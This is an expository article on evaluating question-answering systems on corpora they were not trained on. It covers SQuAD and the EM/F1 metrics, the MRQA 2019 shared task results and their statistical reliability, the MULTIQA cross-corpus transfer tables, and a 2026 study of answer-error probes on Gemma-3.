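# Testing Reading Comprehension Systems on Question-Answering Corpora They Were Not Trained On: Design Choices and Limits

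## What it means to test a reading system on an unseen corpus

Reading comprehension, in natural language processing, is the task of answering a question from a passage supplied with it. A collection of such questions, with their passages and answers, is called a question-answering corpus. One example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which holds 107,785 questions. One of its Wikipedia passages describes precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". When the answer must be a span, meaning a stretch of words copied from the passage, the task is called extractive question answering.

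Researchers usually train a system on one part of a corpus and score it on another part of the same corpus. A system that scores well may have learned to find answers in text, or it may have learned patterns specific to that corpus, such as what its question writers liked to ask about, which words they reused, and how long their answers were. Scoring the system on a corpus it was not trained on helps distinguish these explanations, though imperfectly.

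### How a system produces an answer

A span-prediction system picks two positions in the passage, a start and an end. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used neural network of that name, sets out one version. The network takes in the question and passage together and turns each passage word i into a vector T_i, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Training on question-answer pairs introduces just two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The span from word i to word j gets the score

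S·T_i + E·T_j, with j ≥ i,

and the system returns the span with the highest score. In the precipitation example the best start and the best end should both fall on "gravity".

A system that answers by selecting a span of the passage has n(n+1)/2 possible answers in a passage of n words. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) report in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* that SQuAD passages average 137 tokens (roughly, words), and a passage of that length contains 9,453 spans. Such a system cannot add two figures, and it cannot decline to answer unless its builders provide for that. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, did so by adding a trainable "no answer" score to the system's scores for start positions and another to its scores for end positions. Their system gives no answer when that option is more probable than the best span.

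A text-generating language model has no such restriction. It receives the passage and question as text and continues with more text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark for these models, tests them this way on a corpus of questions about CNN news articles and compares their output with the reference answers. For the precipitation question, the output could be "gravity", "it falls because of gravity", or something found nowhere in the passage. The model might also be right without the passage, since a system pretrained on a large body of text hardly needs this paragraph to connect rain with gravity. This makes its score harder to interpret as a score for reading.

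### Exact match and F1

Both kinds of system usually get the same two marks, which Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of predicted words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that also occur in the prediction, and

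F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In an example adapted from Sen and Saffari's *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), the system predicts "King Charles III" and the reference is "Charles III", so EM is 0. Two of the three predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Swapping the prediction and the reference would exchange precision and recall, leaving F1 at 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The score for a corpus is the average over its questions, usually on a scale of 100.

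People do not score 100 on SQuAD either. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, and got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches were over how much to include in the answer, such as "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, measured people on SQuAD by another method and got an F1 of 80.7. Human F1 therefore differs by about six points between the two methods, which is reason enough for some caution about claims that a system has passed "human level" on this corpus.

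### Degrees of "unseen"

The least demanding test uses new examples from a corpus the system was trained on. Rajpurkar and colleagues split their 536 articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so the test questions are about articles absent from the training data. But the questions all came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions and used the same interface. Such examples are called in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data and were collected by the same procedure.

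An unseen corpus contributes no examples to the system's training. Other people built it, often for another purpose, so its texts come from a different source and its questions were gathered differently. The system still has to find the answer in the passage, but the material is out-of-distribution.

An unseen corpus may also require a skill that was absent from training. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write questions that require operations such as subtraction, counting or sorting, and accepted only those that a reading system running in the background got wrong. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. The answer, 4300000, appears nowhere in the passage, so a system that can only select a span of text cannot return it; the background system answered "$16.3 million".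 The best existing system in 2019 reached 32.7 F1 on DROP, against 96.4 for human experts, and a new model with a component for counting, addition and subtraction reached 47.0. A poor score on DROP from a system trained only on SQuAD is therefore weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar text, since the arithmetic alone could explain the failure.

Many unseen corpora test a skill that is only partly new to the system. To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two related Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that need both. The answers are mostly spans of text, so a system trained on SQuAD can attempt them. But Yang and colleagues point out that most SQuAD questions can be answered by matching the question to a single sentence, and that method will not work well on HotpotQA. The system's score would therefore combine the effects of a new corpus and a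 partly new skill.

A test can also be demanding when its questions come from the same corpus as the training questions. Levy and colleagues used templates to turn database relations into questions. The relation between a person and an occupation, for example, became "What did x do for a living?", with a name in place of x. New phrasings of relations seen in training lowered their system's F1 by only 4% in relative terms, but on relations absent from training, F1 was 41%. The label "held-out corpus" therefore describes where the test questions came from, not how much they differ from the training questions.

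### What changes when the corpus changes

It helps to think of a corpus as a probability distribution from which each example is one draw:

P(passage, question, answer) = P(passage) × P(question | passage) × P(answer | passage, question)

P(passage) describes which texts the collectors used. P(question | passage) describes what people ask about a given text, and P(answer | passage, question) describes what annotators mark as correct given both. The identity holds whatever order the collectors worked in. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues write their corpus as p(question, page) × p(answer | question, page), because they began with questions people had typed into Google and then took the top-ranked Wikipedia page from the search results.

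Moving from SQuAD to NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues' corpus of CNN articles, changes the distribution of passages, P(passage). The passages are news stories instead of encyclopedia paragraphs, and their average length rises from 137 tokens to 599 in the versions that Fisch and colleagues prepared. A span predictor therefore has about nineteen times as many candidate answer spans to choose from.

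Moving from SQuAD to TriviaQA changes P(question | passage). Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took TriviaQA's questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for texts containing the answers. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A SQuAD crowdworker, given the same passage about the campaign and asked to write five questions in about four minutes, would more likely have asked when it took place or who won. Joshi and colleagues judged that 40% of a sample of TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia evidence needed information from several sentences. Rajpurkar and colleagues put the figure at 13.6% for their SQuAD sample.

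The remaining factor, P(answer | passage, question), includes the convention for what counts as the answer, which is easy to overlook. For example, given a sentence that describes Steve Jobs as an American businessman, inventor and industrial designer, and a question about what he did for a living, Levy and colleagues wanted "businessman" as one of the answers, but many annotators chose spans like "American businessman". Both answers reflect a correct reading of the sentence, yet a system that learned the longer form from its training corpus gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67 when the reference is the shorter one. Conventions differ a good deal between corpora. SearchQA (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017), a corpus of clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, includes only answers of three words or fewer, while whole clauses make up 18.3% of the answers in NewsQA and 3.7% of those in SQuAD.

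Real corpora rarely differ in only one factor, so when a system scores lower on a new corpus, we can't tell from the score which difference caused the drop. The table shows how eight widely used corpora were made. RACE, which is unlike the others, was collected from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18 (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017). Each question has four options, and the correct one need not use the passage's words.

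| Corpus | Who wrote the questions | Text | Did the writer see the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia paragraphs | Yes |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | No, only the headline and summary points |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Web pages and Wikipedia articles found afterwards | No |
| SearchQA | Writers of *Jeopardy!* | Google search snippets found afterwards | No |
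| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Yes, both |
| Natural Questions | Google users | Wikipedia pages found afterwards | No |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia passages, many full of numbers | Yes |
| RACE | English teachers | Exam passages | Yes |

The entry for NewsQA is a judgement on which researchers disagree. Joshi and colleagues do not count its questions as independent of the text, because the summary points condense the article. Fisch and colleagues count them as independent. Both classifications are defensible, because the question writers knew the gist of the story but not its wording. The choice depends on which kind of knowledge matters for the purpose of the classification.

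### Why researchers turned to other corpora

Scores on SQuAD rose quickly. The logistic regression model that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the corpus in 2016 had an F1 of 51.0. In 2019, *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues) reported an F1 of 94.6 on version 1.1, above the human score of 91.2 given in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). New examples from SQuAD could not show whether machines had overtaken people at reading or the test had stopped measuring reading.

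In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained a 110-million-parameter BERT on SQuAD and scored it on four other corpora without further training. They removed unanswerable questions, so every remaining question had an answer to find. In a separate experiment, they trained BERT on all five corpora together, plus two collections for a sentence-comparison task. The F1 scores were as follows.

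| Test corpus | BERT trained on SQuAD only | BERT trained on all the corpora |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC (questions from a dialogue about a Wikipedia article) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (questions about the roles of words in one sentence) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE (the template questions of Levy and colleagues) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

The left-hand column drew attention for its 51-point fall from SQuAD to TriviaQA, but the right-hand column is needed to tell whether a drop comes mainly from poor generalisation or from a harder corpus. The same kind of network gained 37 points on TriviaQA and 33 on QA-ZRE when it was trained on examples from those corpora, so it was capable of answering the questions but had lacked exposure to the corpora's texts, questions or answer conventions. Training on QuAC added less than 4 points, so most of the 30-point shortfall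 against SQuAD reflects how hard QuAC was for this network, even with training on it.

A rival system built on an older network, ELMo, scored lower than BERT on SQuAD (81.8) but higher on QA-ZRE (60.2 against 55.3), so the better system on the familiar corpus was not always better elsewhere. Yogatama and colleagues tuned their settings on the same SQuAD examples they report, which inflates BERT's 86.5. Their TriviaQA evaluation also used only 300 questions, but neither problem comes close to explaining the 51-point gap.

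They concluded that models were "overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets". That conclusion is fair but incomplete, because their own results also show a good deal of transfer. In the reverse experiment, a BERT trained on the other corpora and on sentence comparison reached 62.9 F1 on SQuAD before it was trained on any SQuAD examples. A system can learn both a general ability to find answers and habits specific to particular datasets in the same training run, and the practical question is how much each contributes to its score.

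All of these scores come from small networks from 2019, so 35.6 is not an estimate of how a 2026 language model would score on TriviaQA. Corpora from that period are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), which uses language models to build a graph of facts and retrieve context from it, includes 500 questions from the HotpotQA development set in its tests. Those questions have been public since 2018, so if a model was pretrained on text gathered after that, the claim that it never trained on the corpus needs checking.

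## A complete example: the MRQA 2019 shared task

In 2019, Fisch and colleagues ran a competition that tested question-answering systems on unseen corpora, with six corpora for training and twelve held out. They called it the MRQA 2019 shared task, after the workshop that hosted it, Machine Reading for Question Answering. In a shared task, research teams build systems for the same data under the same rules, and the organisers score them. Ten teams took part in this one, which ran from May to August. The organisers published each system's score on each corpus as well as the ranking, so readers can judge how reliable the ranking is.

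### Three groups of corpora

Fisch and colleagues divided 18 existing corpora into three groups of six. The training corpora were SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with about 517,000 training examples between them. Scores on these did not count towards the ranking.

For six of the held-out corpora, teams received development data, which are labelled examples for comparing versions of a system. They could check whether a change helped on biomedical questions, for example, but could not train on those questions. The organisers withheld both the data and the names of the other six. They explain on the workshop's web page, MRQA's *Machine Reading for Question Answering* (2019), that they wanted development data so teams could measure their progress, and hidden corpora to discourage solutions tailored to the particular tests. They had first announced five corpora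 of each kind.

| Held-out corpus | Passages | Source of the questions | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Abstracts of biomedical articles | Biomedical experts | 1,504 | 1,518 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | 1,503 | 1,501 |
| DuoRC | Film plot summaries | Crowdworkers who had read a different summary | 1,501 | 1,503 |
| RACE | English exams | Teachers | 674 | 1,502 |
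| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia sentences | Templates | 2,948 | 1,500 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | The textbooks | 1,503 | 1,508 |
| BioProcess | A biology textbook | Biologists | hidden | 219 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Web snippets | Crowdworkers rephrasing database queries | hidden | 1,500 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | Crowdworkers | hidden | 1,501 |
| QAMR | Wikipedia sentences | Crowdworkers | hidden | 1,524 |
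| QAST | Transcripts of lectures | Native English speakers | hidden | 220 |
| TREC | Wikipedia | Question-answering contests of 1999–2002 | hidden | 1,021 |

The organisers call Levy and colleagues' template questions RelationExtraction. They converted all the corpora to one extractive format, so their version of DROP excludes questions whose answers are not spans of the passage.

The organisers aimed for 1,500 test questions per corpus, but BioProcess, QAST and TREC were too small. Several questions often share a passage, so the organisers split the development and test data by passage. Splitting by question could have let a team tune its system on passages, such as film plots, that came up again in the test.

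### The rules and the score

The six training corpora were the only question-answering data teams could train on. Otherwise, a team could have gathered more corpora, perhaps including one of the hidden ones, and the ranking would have partly reflected who had collected the most. The task's official repository, MRQA (2019), lists two other permitted datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, which contain sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. *D-NET* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which describes the winning entry from the Chinese company Baidu, reports that a system also had to run on a single graphics processor within a time limit. Teams could choose which pretrained network to start from, and the choice mattered a great deal.

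Systems competed on macro-averaged F1:

Score = (F1 on corpus 1 + F1 on corpus 2 + … + F1 on corpus 12) / 12

The macro-average counts each corpus equally, whatever its size. A micro-average would pool all 15,017 test questions and weight them equally. Macro-averaging suits a test of whether a system can handle many kinds of material, because no large corpus can dominate the score. However, questions in small corpora weigh more, so one question from QAST counts as much as 6.8 from MCTest.

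### The ranking

Fisch and colleagues supplied two baselines, BERT-Base and BERT-Large, each trained on a mixture of up to 75,000 examples from each training corpus. They published scores for nine of the ten teams. Three of the nine did not describe their systems, so the table lists the networks named in their entries' titles: FT_XLNet, BERT-cased-whole-word and BERT-Multi-Finetune.

| System | Pretrained network | Training corpora (development data) | Known six | Hidden six | All twelve |
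|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| FT_XLNet | XLNet | 82.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | BERT | 79.4 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 57.9 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| *BERT-Large baseline* | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
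| BERT-Multi-Finetune | BERT | 74.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| *BERT-Base baseline* | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt | BERT-Base | 71.1 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 56.1 |

D-Net beat the BERT-Large baseline by 10.7 points. Every system, including the baselines, did better on the six hidden corpora than on the six known ones, so the hidden corpora were probably easier.

### What the teams tried

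One of the more useful changes concerned long passages. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the baseline cut longer passages into overlapping chunks. It trained only on chunks that contained the answer, but at test time it searched every chunk and returned the highest-scoring span. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the fix used in Delphi, Apple's entry, and reports that 47.3% of all training chunks contained no answer, as did more than half of the chunks from TriviaQA and SearchQA. A network that never trains on such chunks does not learn to give their spans low scores, so a vaguely relevant phrase in one can outscore the right answer elsewhere.

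Longpre and colleagues therefore kept the empty chunks in training and set their correct output to "no answer". At test time they ignored that option and took the best span from any chunk. With a base-size XLNet, a pretrained network newer than BERT, average F1 on the development data of the known held-out corpora rose from 59.6 to 61.2. With shorter chunks of 200 tokens, more of which are empty, F1 rose from 52.1 to 59.7. BERT-Base gained only 0.6 points with the longer chunks. The change is useful, but it is hardly a method for generalising to new corpora. It removes a mismatch between training and testing, and with the longer chunks XLNet gained more on the training corpora (4.2 points) than on the held-out ones.

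Teams also looked at which training corpora helped. Su, Xu and colleagues (2019), who describe the HLTC entry in *Generalizing Question Answering System with Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained XLNet on one corpus at a time. Averaged over the development data of the six known held-out corpora, F1 was 61.5 for the model trained on SQuAD, 48.8 for the one trained on TriviaQA and 35.7 for the one trained on SearchQA. Mixing all six training corpora gave 63.3, less than two points better than SQuAD alone. Training on the six one after another gave 62.0.

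Longpre and colleagues saw the same weakness in the two trivia corpora. Repeating an example for every occurrence of its answer in the passage had inflated both corpora's share of the training data, so they stopped doing it. For many runs they also sampled less from SearchQA, which they say raised F1 "marginally".

Several more elaborate ideas did not help. Longpre and colleagues translated questions and passages into German and back to get paraphrases for extra training data. Their large XLNet averaged 68.1 on the known held-out corpora without the paraphrases and at most 67.5 with them. Li and colleagues added the sentence pairs of MultiNLI as a second training task, and F1 fell from 67.5 to 66.9, although the CLER team reported a gain of 0.7 from a similar addition.

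The most direct attempt at generalisation came from Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*. They reasoned that features which reveal the corpus an example came from are unlikely to help on a new corpus, so training should remove them. They added a second network, called a discriminator, which takes BERT's summary vector for the question and passage and predicts which of the six training corpora they belong to. BERT then trains to minimise

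L = L_QA + λ·L_adv

L_QA is the usual penalty for wrong start and end positions. L_adv measures how far the discriminator's prediction is from an even spread over the six corpora, so it is smallest when the discriminator cannot tell them apart. The weight λ was 0.01, and training alternated between the two networks.

Fisch and colleagues report that adversarial training added 1.9 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large. The 0.4 is an average of much larger gains and losses on individual corpora. Compared with the BERT-Large baseline, the adversarial system scored 5.2 points higher on TREC and 4.8 higher on TextbookQA, but 6.1 lower on BioASQ and 3.0 lower on QAST. It scored higher on seven corpora and lower on five. The average change could easily have been negative on a different set of twelve corpora.

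### How much of the ranking was pretraining?

The top four systems all used XLNet and scored between 69.0 and 72.5, while no system built on BERT scored above 66.3. Fisch and colleagues credit the change of network alone with a significant gain. The entries also differed in other ways, so the ranking alone cannot show how large that gain was.

Longpre and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained base-size versions of both networks on the same data, with the empty chunks included, and got 58.0 for BERT and 61.2 for XLNet on the known held-out corpora. The 3.2-point gain from changing the network is larger than the gains from most of the teams' other ideas. XLNet was pretrained with a different method from BERT and on much more text, and this experiment does not separate the effects of those two differences.

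Even networks called BERT can differ widely in their earlier training. On the development data for the known held-out corpora, the BERT-Large baseline scored 58.7 by the repository's figures. Li and colleagues got 66.4 in their experiments with a BERT of the same size, before adding any of their own training tasks. Other researchers had already fine-tuned that network on SQuAD 2.0 and on machine-generated questions, which are question-answering data from outside the permitted set, and Li and colleagues did not use it in their submission. The 7.7-point difference may come partly from other training settings, but it shows how much can depend on what a network learned before the experiment. A later result supports this. *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (2021) reports that RoBERTa-Base, a successor to BERT with about 128 million parameters, averaged 62.1 on the six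 known held-out corpora after ordinary training on the six training corpora, which is higher than the BERT-Large baseline even though the network is less than half the size.

Ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several trained networks, contributed less. Li and colleagues compared combinations on the same development data:

| Networks combined | F1 |
|---|---|
| Four BERTs | 68.3 |
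| Four XLNets | 69.6 |
| One XLNet and one ERNIE 2.0 (submitted) | 69.7 |
| One XLNet, one ERNIE 2.0 and one BERT | 70.4 |

ERNIE 2.0 is Baidu's own pretrained network. An ensemble of two different networks did as well as an ensemble of four networks of the same kind, and the time limit kept the team from submitting an ensemble of three. Delphi ran a single XLNet, so ensembling could account for some or all of D-Net's lead over it.

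The eleven systems ranked almost the same on the held-out corpora as on the training corpora, with only three pairs of neighbours swapped. If methods for generalising had decided the competition, some systems should have ranked much higher on the held-out corpora. CLER is some evidence to the contrary, since it was built on BERT-Large and finished 4.3 points above the baseline on the held-out corpora. But it combined an ensemble of three networks with an extra training task and an extra layer, and its score on the training corpora also rose by 3.9 points. The ranking mostly reflected how well each system did reading comprehension in general, which depended most on its pretrained network.

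### Training the baseline on the target corpora

Fisch and colleagues tested how much of the baseline's deficit came from lack of exposure to the held-out corpora. They trained BERT-Large further on the development data of each known held-out corpus separately, then scored it on the test portion of the same corpus. If a few examples were enough to catch up with D-Net, the baseline had mainly lacked exposure.

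The extra training raised the baseline's average F1 by 4.6 points, to about 62.0. This closed 40% of the gap to D-Net, which scored 68.9 on the same six corpora without the extra training. The baseline fully caught up only on RelationExtraction, where D-Net had led by just 4.3 points. Fisch and colleagues point out that this corpus covers a limited number of relations, so examples from it are unusually informative. It also had the most development data, with 2,948 examples compared with 674 for RACE.

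They conclude that D-Net is the stronger system overall, and its higher score on the training corpora supports this. The experiment provides less evidence about how much of the remaining gap is permanent, because Yogatama and colleagues saw their large gains from training on the full target corpora, and a few hundred or a few thousand examples are a poor substitute. It also doesn't show how much D-Net would have gained from the same treatment.

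### Is D-Net better than Delphi?

D-Net finished 1.7 points ahead of Delphi. The scores on individual corpora, here in F1, give an idea of how secure that lead is.

| Corpus | BERT-Large baseline | Delphi | D-Net | D-Net minus Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 66.6 | 72.0 | 75.3 | +3.3 |
| DROP | 43.5 | 58.9 | 61.5 | +2.6 |
| DuoRC | 55.1 | 63.4 | 66.6 | +3.2 |
| RACE | 41.4 | 53.9 | 53.5 | −0.4 |
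| RelationExtraction | 84.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 | +1.1 |
| TextbookQA | 53.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 | +2.1 |
| BioProcess | 63.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 | +1.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 59.1 | 62.3 | 68.3 | +6.0 |
| MCTest | 72.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 | +0.6 |
| QAMR | 67.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 | +0.8 |
| QAST | 80.8 | 89.9 | 88.8 | −1.1 |
| TREC | 53.6 | 65.8 | 66.8 | +1.0 |

D-Net leads on ten corpora and Delphi on two, RACE and QAST. The differences add up to 20.6, and dividing by 12 gives 1.72. ComplexWebQuestions alone supplies 6.0/12 = 0.5 of that. (A micro-average would have put the lead at 2.0.)

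Both systems answered the same questions, so the natural thing to analyse is the difference on each corpus. This removes the variation that comes from some corpora being harder than others. The twelve differences have a standard deviation of 1.89, which makes the standard error of their mean 1.89/√12 = 0.55. For twelve values, a 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 2.20 standard errors either way:

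1.72 ± 2.20 × 0.55, or about 0.5 to 2.9.

The interval excludes zero, so the lead is reasonably consistent across these corpora. Without ComplexWebQuestions, the mean lead falls to 1.3 points and the interval becomes 0.4 to 2.3, which still excludes zero. Delphi took second place, beating FT_XLNet by 0.2 points on average, but it led on seven corpora and trailed on five. The same calculation gives an interval from −0.3 to 0.8, so the competition did not establish which of those two was better.

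D-Net's published scores on ComplexWebQuestions are also odd. Its EM is 67.8 and its F1 is 68.3, only half a point apart, while every other system's EM on this corpus is between 6.7 and 9.3 points below its F1. D-Net's twelve EM scores also average 60.7, but the leaderboard that Longpre and colleagues reproduce gives 60.4, a difference too large to come from rounding. At least one of the EM figures may therefore be a misprint. The calculation above uses the F1 scores because their average does match the official overall score.

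### Small corpora and chosen corpora

The interval above concerns variation between corpora. Within each corpus there is also sampling error, because the test questions are only some of those that its makers could have asked. For EM, where each answer is right or wrong, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). D-Net's EM on QAST was 75.0 on 220 questions, so

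1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 220) = 0.057,

or about ±6 points. With 1,500 questions it would have been about ±2. Six points on one corpus shift the macro-average by half a point, which is more than the distance between second and third place.

This affects how to interpret Delphi's lead on QAST. Its EM there was 78.6, or 173 right answers to D-Net's 165. The significance of that eight-answer margin depends on how many questions only one of the two systems got right. Suppose there were 14 such questions, and Delphi got 11 of them right and D-Net got 3. If each system had been equally likely to win each one, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time.

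QAST also affects an analysis by Li and colleagues, who asked whether D-Net did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. They found that it averaged 72.4 F1 on corpora drawn from Wikipedia and the web and 72.6 on all the others, and concluded that the source of the documents made little difference. But the two averages are this close only because the second includes QAST, a corpus of 220 questions on which D-Net scored 88.8. Without QAST, the second average is 69.9.

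More test questions would shrink these errors but would not fix the problem of how the corpora were chosen. The interval from 0.5 to 2.9 assumes that the twelve corpora were drawn at random from a larger population. In fact, the organisers picked English corpora that other researchers had already published, with answers that could be marked as spans, and they picked them to differ from one another. Four of the twelve use Wikipedia passages, as do three of the training corpora. Because the twelve are not a random sample of any known population, the interval describes how consistent D-Net's lead was across these corpora and does not predict its lead on others. Even if the corpora had been drawn at random, the predicted lead on a single new corpus would range from about −2.6 to 6.1, because the lead varies so much from one corpus to the next.

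### Error probes on Gemma-3

Researchers still use the MRQA corpora, often without the six hidden test corpora. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) compares systems that select spans with systems that generate text, using the six training corpora and the six development corpora.

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, used the corpora for a different purpose. They asked whether wrong answers from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight language model from Google, can be predicted from the model's internal state just before it answers. Their probe is a linear classifier that estimates the risk of error from the 2,560 numbers one layer of the model computes at the end of the prompt, and it leaves Gemma unchanged. If a probe worked on unfamiliar questions, a system could use it to send the risky ones to a person before the model starts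 answering.

Jafar and colleagues took 647 questions from the development data of each of five MRQA training corpora, all except NewsQA. They counted an answer as an error if it was not an exact match and its F1 was below 0.50. Gemma got 8.5% of the SQuAD test questions and 55.4% of the SearchQA test questions wrong. Each of these corpora, which were used for training in 2019, was held out in turn from the probe's training, but Gemma may have seen them before.

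The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes averaged 0.759 on the corpus they were trained on and 0.709 on a different one. Scores on a different corpus ranged from 0.526, close to guessing, for a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on HotpotQA, to 0.834 for one trained on TriviaQA and tested on SearchQA, the two trivia corpora.

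A probe trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth scored 0.763. Keeping only the 250 numbers that best separated right from wrong answers in the training corpora raised this to 0.807, but much of the gain came from making the probe smaller. Keeping 250 random numbers gave 0.788, and the interval for the difference between the two selections, −0.007 to 0.040, includes zero. A method designed to make the probe's errors more even across corpora scored 0.790, against 0.795 for the same training procedure without that feature. Like adversarial training in 2019, this method was aimed specifically at generalisation and added little once the comparison was fair.

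Jafar and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the 130 test questions within each corpus. They state that they treated the five corpora as fixed, so the intervals do not cover how results would vary across future collections.

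## Choosing which corpora to train on and which to hold out

Fisch and colleagues chose one set of corpora for every team to use. Anyone who builds a new test has to choose again, and the choice can change a score by more than most improvements to a system do. Talmor and Berant (2019) measured this effect in *MULTIQA* by training the same network separately on each corpus and testing each version on the others.

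### Ten corpora tested against one another

Seven of their ten corpora have already come up: SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, DROP and ComplexWebQuestions. The other three are CQ, which has about 2,000 real Google queries; ComQA, which has questions from the community site WikiAnswers; and WikiHop, which uses a name and a database relation in place of a written question.

A corpus could look like better training material only because it is larger. Talmor and Berant therefore took 75,000 examples from each of the five large corpora. They used TriviaQA in two versions, one with snippets from Google searches and one with Wikipedia pages, which makes six training sets. A seventh, the mixture, has 15,000 examples from each of the five corpora. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT-Base. Each row is a test corpus and each column is a training set, except the last column, which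 gives scores for a network trained on the test corpus itself.

| Test corpus | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA (snippets) | TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | HotpotQA | Mixture | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | – | 60.4 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 54.5 | – | 78.0 |
| NewsQA | 31.8 | – | 12.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 25.6 | – | 46.0 |
| SearchQA | 8.4 | 10.1 | – | 39.2 | 27.8 | 19.6 | – | 52.2 |
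| TriviaQA (snippets) | 37.8 | 37.6 | 53.2 | – | – | 37.3 | – | 60.7 |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 33.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 | – | – | 34.9 | – | 50.1 |
| HotpotQA | 11.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 8.7 | – | – | 24.2 |
| CQ | 23.6 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 30.3 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 12.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 27.1 |
| ComQA | 20.0 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 30.9 | 51.6 |
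| WikiHop | 4.6 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 52.9 |
| DROP | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 17.9 |

In the first row, the network scores 78.0 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD, 60.4 when trained on NewsQA, and 23.3 when trained on SearchQA. SQuAD is unseen in the last two cases, and the network and amount of training data are the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the choice of training corpus.

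A system trained on one corpus may do poorly on another that requires the same skill. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, yet a network trained on HotpotQA scored 10.2 on WikiHop, while one trained on WikiHop scored 52.9. Talmor and Berant attribute this gap to the artificial form of WikiHop's questions. Their explanation is supported by a further experiment, in which a network trained on other corpora and then on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples scored 50.5.

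Even with the best single training corpus for each test corpus, scores were on average 31.5% lower, in relative terms, than with training on the test corpus itself. For BERT, the results ranged from a loss of 76% on WikiHop to a gain of 15% on CQ. CQ's own training set has only 1,300 examples, so 75,000 examples from elsewhere were more useful. Scores from training on the test corpus itself are therefore a reference point that a system can exceed when its training set is small.

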